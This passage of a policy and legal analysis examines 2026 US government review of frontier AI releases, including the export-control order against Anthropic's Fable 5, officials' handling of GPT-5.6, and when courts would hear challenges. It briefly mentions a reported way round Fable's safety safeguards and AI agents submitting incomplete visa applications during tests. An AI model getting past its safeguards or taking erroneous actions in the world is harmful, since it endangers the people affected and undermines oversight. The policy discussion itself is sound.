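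On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner quotes the report as evidence that government approval had become normal practice. The public still does not know what officials tested in those 12 days, or what would have led them to refuse.

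### The August framework and the Clayton task force

The executive order required officials to design the voluntary framework by 1 August. On 3 August an official announced that it was complete, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unknowns, including which models it covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI followed the framework when it released Astra in September.

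Jay Clayton has led the new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, since October with three other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They report to the President and his chief of staff. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend the government's role in overseeing AI, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). They have no announced power to hold a release, and Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models.

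So far, Clayton has talked mainly about incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that on 17 October he said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the task force was considering compulsory reporting. His example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during tests. A reporting rule will need a clear definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that four years after Congress required reports of serious cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of which ones count.

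On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and to deal with Clayton's group. The task force's founding memorandum, summarised in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), is about enforcing the law against misuse and has no procedure for reviewing releases.

On 3 December members of Clayton's task force met the companies that had signed the September accord. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will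 coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These dates make the accord easier to check, but they don't settle what officials may do about a model they dislike.

### What documents show and what depends on reporting

The evidence for this account varies a good deal in strength.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The June review process is voluntary | Text of the executive order |
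| Commerce required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published, and Anthropic's statement |
| The concern was a way round Fable's safeguards | Anthropic's account and a government statement, with no published test results |
| Amazon supplied the report behind the order | CNN's reporting, with no source named |
| Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Public statements by OpenAI and Altman |
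| Officials approved OpenAI's partners | CNN's reporting; OpenAI said only that it had shared their names |
| Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Axios's reporting |
| Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments | The Wall Street Journal's reporting, which Tillipman relays |
| The August framework is finished | The White House's word |

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) gives CNN's account. If Amazon did supply the report, a company that sells its own AI models helped get another company's model withdrawn. Amazon may have been right about the flaw, but officials should have tested the claim independently before relying on it, or immediately afterwards if they thought the danger required them to act first.

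Further evidence comes from a public post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He would have had no reason to write "approve" if he had thought the process was purely voluntary.

### How the review compares with a well-designed gate

The table separates the process in the executive order from what officials actually did that summer.

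| Feature | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The developer may release | The public waits until officials agree |
| Exception | No ground for stopping a release | A security concern that officials did not define |
| Trigger | A score on a secret cyber benchmark | A reported flaw in Fable's safeguards; GPT-5.6's advanced capabilities |
| Reviewer | The NSA director | The Commerce Secretary for Fable; unnamed officials for GPT-5.6 |
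| Powers | Access to the model and a say in choosing partners | A licence requirement with penalties for Fable; a request for GPT-5.6 |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days' access before partner release | None |
| Reasons | Shared with developers "as appropriate" | Spoken evidence to Anthropic; nothing published about GPT-5.6 |
| Appeal | None | No separate reviewer; the companies negotiated |

The exception is the review's weakest feature. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry can be bypassed in some narrow way, so recalling every model with such a flaw would stop nearly all new releases. Officials may not have meant to apply so broad a rule, but a test that every model would fail lets them stop whichever company they choose. The chemicals law had a milder version of this problem, since almost any chemical "may present" a risk.

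A capability trigger is a sensible choice for cyberattacks. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cyber tests are more objective than most because whether a flaw exists and whether a model exploits it are yes-or-no questions. But the benchmark would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because everyone already knew that the underlying model was dangerous without its safeguards. They disagreed about how well the safeguards worked and how much a narrow failure mattered.

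The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. The access period is tied to an outside release, so it leaves out a developer that uses the model only internally. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the danger.

Lutnick decided to stop Fable 5, judged whether the repairs to it were good enough and decided when it could return. No separate body examined any of these decisions. A second official might have reached the same conclusions, but would have had to ask for the evidence.

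The lack of an end date in Lutnick's order is a more serious fault than the thin evidence for it. On the earlier figures, a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, a stop of 19 days, the time Fable 5 was unavailable, is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.05%. Officials can reasonably act on weak evidence for a few weeks if they use the time to find out more. But the order applied "until further notice", so Lutnick could have kept it in force for a year on the same evidence.

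Withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent much less harm if, as Anthropic claimed, attackers could get the same help from other models. With a preventable loss of 1 instead of 99, the risk would have to be above about 5% to justify withdrawal. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, and the government may have had classified evidence that it could not share. An unclassified summary of officials' findings would have let outsiders judge which figure was closer to the truth.

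The executive branch could fix several of these faults without new legislation. An order to withdraw a model could state its grounds, lapse after 14 days unless a different official renewed it, and specify the test that a repaired model must pass. The company could receive the full evidence under security restrictions, and the public could receive a summary. Lutnick could still have acted on 12 June under these rules.

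### Whether the review amounts to a licence

Conner argues that several steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did. Ten days after the President disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its own model at the government's request. Conner infers that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. He also fears that officials could show favouritism by secretly giving one political party early access to a new model, or holding back a company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

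Critics on the right have made a similar complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the process an involuntary preapproval system in which nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. If companies knew the requirements, they could at least build models to meet them.

The administration describes the review as collaboration with industry, and the companies initially welcomed it. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. OpenAI promised within days of the signing to give the government early access, so fear of export controls can't fully explain its cooperation. The security risk was real enough that Anthropic had restricted Mythos before any official told it to. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have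 done the same.

Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe deployments, but it objected that this one had no transparent statutory process or clear technical basis. Conner similarly wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

There is no public record of a developer refusing a request and releasing its model anyway, which would be the most direct test of whether the review is voluntary. Anthropic clearly needed a licence to serve Fable 5 to foreigners, whatever the executive order had said ten days earlier. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI faced no known legal order, but it had just seen the government use export controls against a competitor, and it waited. The review can reasonably be called an approval requirement in practice for that model. Two cases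 in one summer do not establish that every later model needed the same approval, and the secrecy of the August framework makes it hard to find out.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* criticises the executive order as too weak, because a voluntary process cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. This criticism is compatible with Conner's, because officials can use export controls against a company they distrust, while a developer that has attracted no attention has no duty to submit anything. The arrangement therefore gives officials wide discretion without ensuring that they see the most dangerous models.

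### Pressure through government contracts

Tillipman argues that the government could keep its promise not to require a licence and still make the review hard to refuse, because it is a very large customer. She describes three ways taking part could become a condition of selling to the government.

Congress could write the condition into law, as it did for accessibility in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than separate federal and commercial ones, so the purchasing rule changed the wider market.

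The executive branch could also act through its own purchasing rules. FedRAMP, the federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance to agencies. It soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and Congress later put it into statute. Federal principles for AI purchasing have started to become requirements in a similar way, though on a different subject. After the President's order against "woke AI", the Energy Department made compliance with the resulting principles "material" to winning a contract and getting paid.

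The least visible way needs no general rule. A contracting officer could require bidders to have taken part in the review, or could give a better score to those that did. Suppose an agency marks bids out of 100 and awards 10 points for taking part. If Tillbrook stays out, it must score over 10 points more than a participating rival on everything else to beat it. Tillipman expects such scoring advantages to come first and become requirements later.

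A developer with no government contract could also feel the pressure. The Energy Department's clause binds subcontractors at every level, and a main contractor that falsely certifies compliance can face a fraud claim, so it has good reason to demand the same commitments from its model suppliers. Developers had also seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, a decision that was still in litigation.

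Tillipman made this prediction in June, before the framework existed. Her examples come from other programmes, and she cites no contract that requires a developer to take part in this review. Contractors can also resist, as they did when they narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification and delayed it for years. But most agencies cannot test a frontier model themselves, and no official wants to have bought a model that later causes a disaster. Even an optional government assessment would therefore be valuable to a bidder.

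If purchasing rules come to depend on the review, the government will use a secret benchmark to decide who can sell to it. A losing bidder could challenge the published terms of the contract but might never learn why the NSA designated its model or did not designate a rival's.

### Public standards with a classified annex

Tillipman would give the main role back to CAISI, which would publish a common method for assessing models and accredit outside assessors to apply it. The NSA would supply classified information about threats in a confidential annex but would no longer decide which models are covered. She accepts that the test questions and attack methods must stay secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass.

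Using several assessors is meant to answer the security objection that if one agency held every unreleased model, a thief or foreign spy would need to break into only one place. Splitting the work means a single breach would expose less, but it also creates more places to attack, and each would need strong protection.

IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a related division of work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Clayton leads, would gather classified information about threats, and CAISI would contribute what it learns from industry reports and outside evaluations.

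Whether the proposal would work depends on what goes into the annex. If the public standard required only that a model's cyber capabilities be "acceptable" and the annex contained the actual threshold, developers would know no more than they do now. The threshold and the grounds for stopping a release should be public, with only the test material and threat reports classified. As with any published limit, assessors would need to examine near misses. They would also need to vary the secret tests. Tillipman acknowledges that CAISI lacks the resources and statutory backing for the job.

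## When United States courts will hear a challenge

Suppose officials order Tillbrook to withdraw its flaw-finding model, and the company thinks they were wrong. Before an American judge will consider whether the order was lawful, Tillbrook has to show that a court may hear the case. Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that lets people sue over agency decisions that harm them. The judge will ask whether an agency made a final decision, whether that decision harmed the challenger, and whether Congress has barred courts from reviewing it. A challenger who fails on any of these points loses, even if the decision was unlawful.

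### A final decision by an agency

The APA lets people challenge specific agency acts, such as issuing a rule, an order, a licence or a penalty, and specific refusals or failures to act, but not the general way an agency runs a programme.

The act must also be final. Massachusetts lost a U.S. House seat after the 1990 census and challenged the count, objecting among other things that officials had assigned 922,819 military personnel serving overseas to the home states in their files. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an action is final when the agency has finished deciding and the result directly affects the parties. The Secretary of Commerce's report to the President was not final, because the President could still have told the Secretary to change the figures. The President's statement to Congress did affect the states, but the President is not an "agency"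 under the APA.

A gate can easily fall outside the APA. If an agency recommends stopping a model and the President decides, courts can review neither the recommendation nor the decision under the APA. The same would be true of Clayton's task force, which reports to the President, if it began recommending holds.

### Who can show harm

A challenger also needs standing, the right to bring the case. This requires an actual or imminent injury to the challenger that the decision caused and a court could remedy. Tillbrook can easily show such an injury if officials stop its model, but a member of the public who fears the model usually can't.

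Suppose the model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would injure 10,000 people at random in a country of 340 million. The expected harm is 100 injuries, which is a good reason for officials to act. But each resident's risk rises by only about 1 in 3.4 million, and a judge would probably find that too speculative to let a resident sue. An electricity company would have a better chance of being heard if tests had shown that the model could break into its control systems.

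Experts, like other plaintiffs, must show an injury to have standing to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors challenged FDA decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, because they didn't prescribe the drug and couldn't show that the FDA's decisions injured them. AI safety researchers who sued over a release would face the same difficulty.

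### Decisions that Congress leaves to officials

Congress can bar APA review outright, or indirectly by giving an official so much discretion that a judge has no standard to apply.

The second exception is narrow and applies only when a statute is so broad that there is "no law to apply". In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), local people challenged the Secretary of Transportation's approval of a motorway through a park in Memphis. By law, he could not approve such a road unless he first found that there was no feasible alternative. The Court let the case proceed because a judge could check his approval against that condition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*, the Court has typically reserved the exception for decisions that judges traditionally did not review.

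In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a CIA employee who had consistently received excellent or outstanding reports said the agency had dismissed him because he was gay. The law let the CIA's director dismiss any employee whenever he should "deem" it "necessary or advisable" in the national interest. Because of that wording, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the employee could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to argue that the director had misjudged the national interest. But he could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution, because barring such claims requires, in the words of the syllabus, a "heightened showing" that Congress meant to bar them.

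The word "deem" in a stop power limits what a company can argue in court. If the Secretary of Commerce may stop any model "whenever she deems it advisable", Tillbrook can argue only about what she thought, whereas a power to stop a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" would let the company argue that there was no such risk.

### Stopping a model and failing to stop one

Courts are much less willing to review an agency's failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection had asked the FDA to act against the use of the drugs for executions because it had never approved them for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law.

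It gave several reasons. An agency has to decide how to use its staff and money, and knows more than a judge about which violations matter. When it declines to act, it usually isn't using its power against anyone's liberty or property. A refusal also may not give a judge anything definite to examine, as an order does. Finally, refusing to act resembles a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

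Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency precise instructions. The Court contrasted *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), in which a union member had complained about an election. Under the statute, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" such a complaint and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause of a violation, so judges could hold him to that duty. The Court also left open whether judges can review an agency's decision not to act when the agency wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or when it adopts a policy of inaction so extreme that it abandons its responsibilities.

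Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals while giving agencies plenty of room to set priorities. His approach has some appeal for AI releases, because a refusal to act could be the more harmful mistake. On the earlier figures, a wrongful release does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block, yet it is usually the block that reaches a judge. This gives officials who want to stay out of court a reason not to block releases.

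The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits when courts can order an agency to act. Environmental groups sued to make the Bureau of Land Management protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The law required the Bureau to keep the land suitable for preservation, but the Court unanimously held that this duty wasn't specific enough for a judge to enforce. A judge can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. If the law sets a deadline for a decision but leaves its content open, the judge can order the agency to decide but not tell it what to decide.

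A duty to decide within 30 days whether a particular model may be released would pass this test, but a duty to "protect the public from dangerous models" would not.

The default therefore affects who can go to court:

| What officials do | Release unless stopped | No release until cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or refuse the model | Developer can usually sue | Developer can usually sue |
| Allow the model | Usually no decision to challenge | Anyone who can show harm may challenge the clearance |
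| Miss a legal deadline to decide | Model goes out; a court could still order a decision for someone with standing | Developer can ask a court to order a decision |

Since the 2016 change in chemicals law, for example, opponents have had an EPA finding to challenge in court. Before then, EPA simply dropped a chemical from review, which left them little to challenge.

Under a clearance rule, a rival that could show lost sales might also challenge Tillbrook's clearance in order to delay its product. But filing a suit doesn't by itself suspend the clearance. The rival would have to persuade a judge to grant a stay, which would suspend the decision while the court reviews it.

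### A board veto, a telephone call and a designation

If Tillbrook's own review board vetoes a release, the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply because no agency has acted. Shareholders could sue the directors under state company law, but judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully and in good faith. A customer whose contract promised the model might win damages. If Congress instead required an agency to confirm a private reviewer's hold before the hold took effect, Tillbrook could challenge the agency's confirmation in court.

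A telephone request is harder to challenge in court. Suppose an official calls Tillbrook's chief executive on the morning of a release and asks her to wait two weeks, and she agrees. She could lawfully have refused, so the government would argue that it had decided nothing and that she chose to wait. A customer who sued would have to prove that the call caused the delay. People who sued over officials' contacts with social media companies failed on a similar point in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The Supreme Court held that they had not shown a close enough link between particular officials and the companies' decisions about the plaintiffs' posts.

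A company can, however, challenge an official's threat aimed at its speech even without a formal order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York official had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. Tillbrook could bring a similar claim, but it would need evidence of such a threat, and a telephone call may leave none.

If a company refuses a government request, officials may issue an order that someone could challenge in court. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays an account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Officials then issued an order. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and there is no known order about that model to challenge.

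A developer that receives such a call should ask for a written request that states its legal basis and the consequences of refusing. The reply may be a decision that a court can review or an admission that the company is free to refuse. Asking may also annoy officials who will handle the company's next model, and companies have reason to worry about that. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic about a customer's suit over the Fable order, the company replied that it was "grateful to the administration", Gizmodo reported.

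The third case is a designation by the director of the NSA under Executive Order 14409. The NSA is part of an agency, so *Franklin*'s exception for the President doesn't apply. But the framework is voluntary and the designation alone doesn't stop Tillbrook from doing anything, so a judge would probably find that it has no direct effect. She would also struggle to find a standard to apply because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the order doesn't define a covered frontier model.

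The order's text in the Federal Register disclaims enforceable rights, so Tillbrook can't sue merely because officials broke the order, but the disclaimer can't take away rights that Tillbrook already has under a statute or the Constitution. Tillbrook's ability to sue could change if other rules attached consequences to the designation. If an agency refused to buy a designated model that had skipped the review, Tillbrook could challenge that decision and cite the lost sale as its harm.

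### The export-control order against Fable 5

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was plainly a government decision with immediate effects, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is an obstacle to challenging it in court. With two exceptions concerning penalties, the Act exempts the functions officials carry out under it from the APA's main provisions, including those on judicial review. The exclusion is in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense).

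A company can still argue that officials acted *ultra vires* (beyond their legal powers). The leading export-control example is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2020 the Commerce Department put Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, on a list of foreign businesses that generally may not receive American exports. The department accused Esquel of using forced labour, which the company denied.

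To succeed, Esquel had to show that:

- any bar on review was implied rather than express;
- it had no other way to get its claim reviewed; and
- the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition.

Esquel lost on the last point. It argued that the statute required the Secretary to list companies for reasons such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, and mentioned human rights only in a separate provision. The court replied that the Secretary could also take "any other action" necessary to carry out the Act, so nothing clearly prohibited the listing. It added that judges should defer to the executive on foreign affairs and national security. The same court had earlier compared an *ultra vires* claim to a Hail Mary, a desperate long pass in American football.

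Under these rules, Anthropic could have had a good legal argument and still lost. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released". Fable's users see its answers but never its weights or code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Treating a model's reply as a release would be, in the essay's words, "a considerable stretch".

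Under the APA, a judge could decide which reading was better, but in an *ultra vires* case Anthropic would have to show that Commerce's reading was plainly forbidden. Much of Anthropic's argument would rest on the department's own regulations, and the D.C. Circuit doubted whether breaking a regulation can make an action *ultra vires*. Anthropic could also point out that in January the House passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. Esquel made a similar argument from a pending bill, and the court rejected it.

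The statute the government acts under can therefore decide the case. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction against a Pentagon designation after arguing that the evidence was inadequate. The statute behind that designation had no such exclusion. *Contrary to National Security*, an article on export listings, reports that companies on the Commerce Department's list have relied mainly on due process and *ultra vires* claims, and have struggled.

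### Which constitutional claims remain

The export-control exclusion names sections of the APA and says nothing about constitutional claims, so under *Webster* those claims should survive. Anthropic could have raised at least two:

- **Due process.** The government may not take away a protected interest without fair procedure. Anthropic received no written reasons and no hearing before it had to act. Officials could reply that the danger was urgent, and courts sometimes accept a hearing afterwards.
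- **Free speech.** Anthropic could argue that the order restricted the information its models provide, or that officials were punishing the company for its views.

The evidence that the order was meant as punishment is suggestive at best. Rozenshtein reports that the government apparently had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said the order showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But Hegseth didn't issue the order, and officials had received a report of a real flaw, although they and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was.

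Anthropic is at least better placed to make these claims than most companies that face export listings. Many of those companies are foreign, and one with little presence in the United States may have no constitutional rights there. The appeals court in *Changji Esquel* didn't consider how strong such a claim would be, because Esquel's due process claim was not part of the appeal.

### The customer who sued

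Anthropic didn't sue over the Fable order, but one of its customers did. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

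Legion's injury is much more concrete than a citizen's fear of a dangerous model, but the government could dispute who caused it. The order covered only foreigners, and Anthropic cut off everyone else. Legion's best answer is that this was predictable, because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from everyone else. Courts accept harm caused by a third party's predictable reaction to a government order.

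Secrecy can stop a customer from getting even this far. The Commerce Department has used letters of this kind fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, and it doesn't publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Legion sued a week after Bloomberg published this letter. A customer who knew only that a product had disappeared might not know whom to sue.

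Timing was also a problem for Legion, because Lutnick lifted the remaining controls a week after it filed. No ruling in the case seems to have been published. A court generally dismisses a case as moot once there is nothing left for it to remedy. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a suit by the company U.S. Ordnance against the State Department on this ground, and therefore also vacated the lower court's opinion. The department's later decisions had left no continuing harm and no reasonable expectation that it would repeat its actions. Courts make an exception for short-lived actions that the same challenger will probably face again. To use it, Legion would have to show that another order was likely to cut it off, which would be hard to prove from one event.

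### A statutory stop order

A stop order under a new statute would usually be the easiest of the five to challenge. If the FRONTIER Act were law and the Secretary of Commerce issued a final order against Tillbrook's model, the order would be a final agency decision that directly harmed the company. A judge could also compare the evidence with the Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk. The company could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The Kill Switch Act would specify which appeals court hears a challenge and the deadline for filing it.

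Neither bill would do much to help someone who wanted the government to stop a model. Both would allow, but not require, the Secretary to act, so under *Heckler* courts would presumably not review a refusal, even if the model met every condition for an order.

### Clauses that open or narrow access to court

A drafter can change most of these results with a few words.

| Clause | Likely effect |
|---|---|
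| The Secretary "shall" stop a model if she finds a stated risk | Gives a court a duty to enforce once she has made the finding |
| She must answer each petition to stop a model within 30 days, and a refusal is a final decision | Lets a court compel an answer and review a refusal |
| Any official request to delay a release must be in writing, and the developer may challenge it as an order | Gives a company that complied something to challenge |
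| The Secretary makes the final decision, not the President | Keeps the decision under the APA |
| She may act whenever she "deems it advisable" | Leaves little except constitutional claims |
| Decisions under the law are exempt from the APA | Leaves constitutional claims and, in extreme cases, *ultra vires* ones |
| Her decision is "final and is not subject to judicial review" | Probably rules out *ultra vires* claims too |

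The last clause has a precedent in the Export Administration Act of 1979, a predecessor of the current export statute. That act used the same words for some of the Secretary's decisions, as the older text in the U.S. Code shows. Even that wording might not stop a constitutional claim, because it doesn't clearly mention such claims. If Congress tried to bar every constitutional claim, the bar might be unconstitutional.

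Congress also can't waive the standing requirement. It can allow "any person" to petition the Secretary, but a petitioner who sues over a refusal must still show an injury. A petition clause therefore works best for people with something specific at stake, such as the operators of power stations and hospitals that the model might attack.

The petition clause could also overwhelm an agency. If 500 people petitioned against one release, the staff might spend their 30 days writing refusals instead of testing the model. The law could let the Secretary answer similar petitions together and reject without investigation any that offer no new evidence. It should still require written reasons, because a judge reviewing a refusal needs to know why the Secretary refused.

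## What United States courts require of the decision

If a court agrees to hear Tillbrook's challenge to a government stop order, the judge will check whether the official had the legal power to stop the model, gave genuine reasons backed by evidence, treated the company fairly and respected freedom of speech. She won't decide whether the model should be on the market. An official who is right about the danger can still lose on any of those four points.

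### Authority to stop a model

An agency has only the powers Congress gave it. For forty years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may take the agency's view into account.

Congress can still leave some choices to an agency. If a law lets an official act when "appropriate", the judge decides how far that power extends and then checks whether the official used it sensibly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would decide what "imminent" means, and the Secretary of Commerce would have more room to decide whether particular test results met that definition.

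Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, which makes it harder for agencies to rely on old or vague laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use a general clause in the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

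Stopping one model for three weeks might not be significant enough to count, but requiring a licence for every frontier model very probably would be. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could run an approval scheme for AI models.

The most recent ruling on emergency economic powers supports the same conclusion. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. President Trump used it to impose tariffs, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that a power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of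 the statute was enough. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the doctrine's role when it describes it as central to the decision.

The Berman Amendment also bars the President from using the emergency law to restrict "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for this reason. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the Fable order, relied on both the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine, according to Rasser. Officials had cited export-control law for that order, so the amendment would matter only if they turned to emergency powers. Because the export statute excludes most claims under the APA, a judge might never apply *Loper Bright* to such an order.

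### Reasons tied to evidence

Under the APA, a judge must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The car-safety regulator had dropped a rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that carmakers would choose belts and drivers would detach them, so the rule would save few lives. The Supreme Court rejected the decision because the regulator had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

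The Court listed four faults that make a decision arbitrary. Applied to a stop order, they would look like this:

- The official relied on something Congress did not intend her to consider, such as the company's politics.
- She ignored an important part of the problem, such as whether a filter would remove the danger.
- Her explanation contradicted the evidence, for example because the tests she cited showed the model failing to break in.
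- Her explanation was too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

This test is fairly lenient. A judge who would have allowed the deployment must still uphold the order stopping it if a reasonable official could have issued that order on the same evidence. But the judge looks at the reasons and evidence the official had at the time, and government lawyers can't defend a weak order with a better reason they think of later. The official therefore has to put the reasons and evidence on file before issuing the order.

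The stated reasons must also be the real ones. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that an official could reasonably have chosen to ask the question, but it sent the decision back by five votes to four because the stated reason was contrived.

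Officials can have more than one motive, and judges don't normally look for hidden ones. The census case came out as it did because the gap between the explanation and the record was unusually wide. A Commerce Secretary who stopped Tillbrook's model after a rival complained would be safe if she first checked the complaint and acted on what she found, but not if she had promised the rival a ban before checking.

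### Notice and a chance to reply

Judges use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the Fifth Amendment's due process clause requires. They weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far additional procedures would reduce it, and the burden those procedures would place on the government.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) applied this test to national security. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the bar didn't cover the company's claim to a fair procedure. The government could withhold classified evidence, but it had to tell Ralls what it planned to do,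 show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to rebut that evidence.

The same court extended this reasoning in August 2026, when Garcia (2026), writing for the court, ruled for the Chinese technology company Hesai. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies". A damaging label doesn't by itself trigger the right to due process, but this one also made Hesai ineligible for certain government contracts. The court found that the combination did trigger the right, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains. The Pentagon should therefore have given Hesai notice, the unclassified material and at least a chance to answer in writing before listing it.

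A hearing afterwards is enough in a genuine emergency, such as when officials must freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Advance notice could also defeat a ban on publishing model weights. If officials told Tillbrook on Monday that they would ban publication on Friday, the company could publish on Tuesday. For a hosted model, the case for skipping notice depends on how much harm the model could do in the few days the company would need to reply, and the official should record her estimate of that harm.

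### When a release rule becomes a licence to speak

American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak. If publishing a model counts as speech, a requirement to get government approval before publishing one is such a rule.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set procedural limits on film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it accepted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a censor must either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the censor must prove its case there, and that the court must decide promptly.

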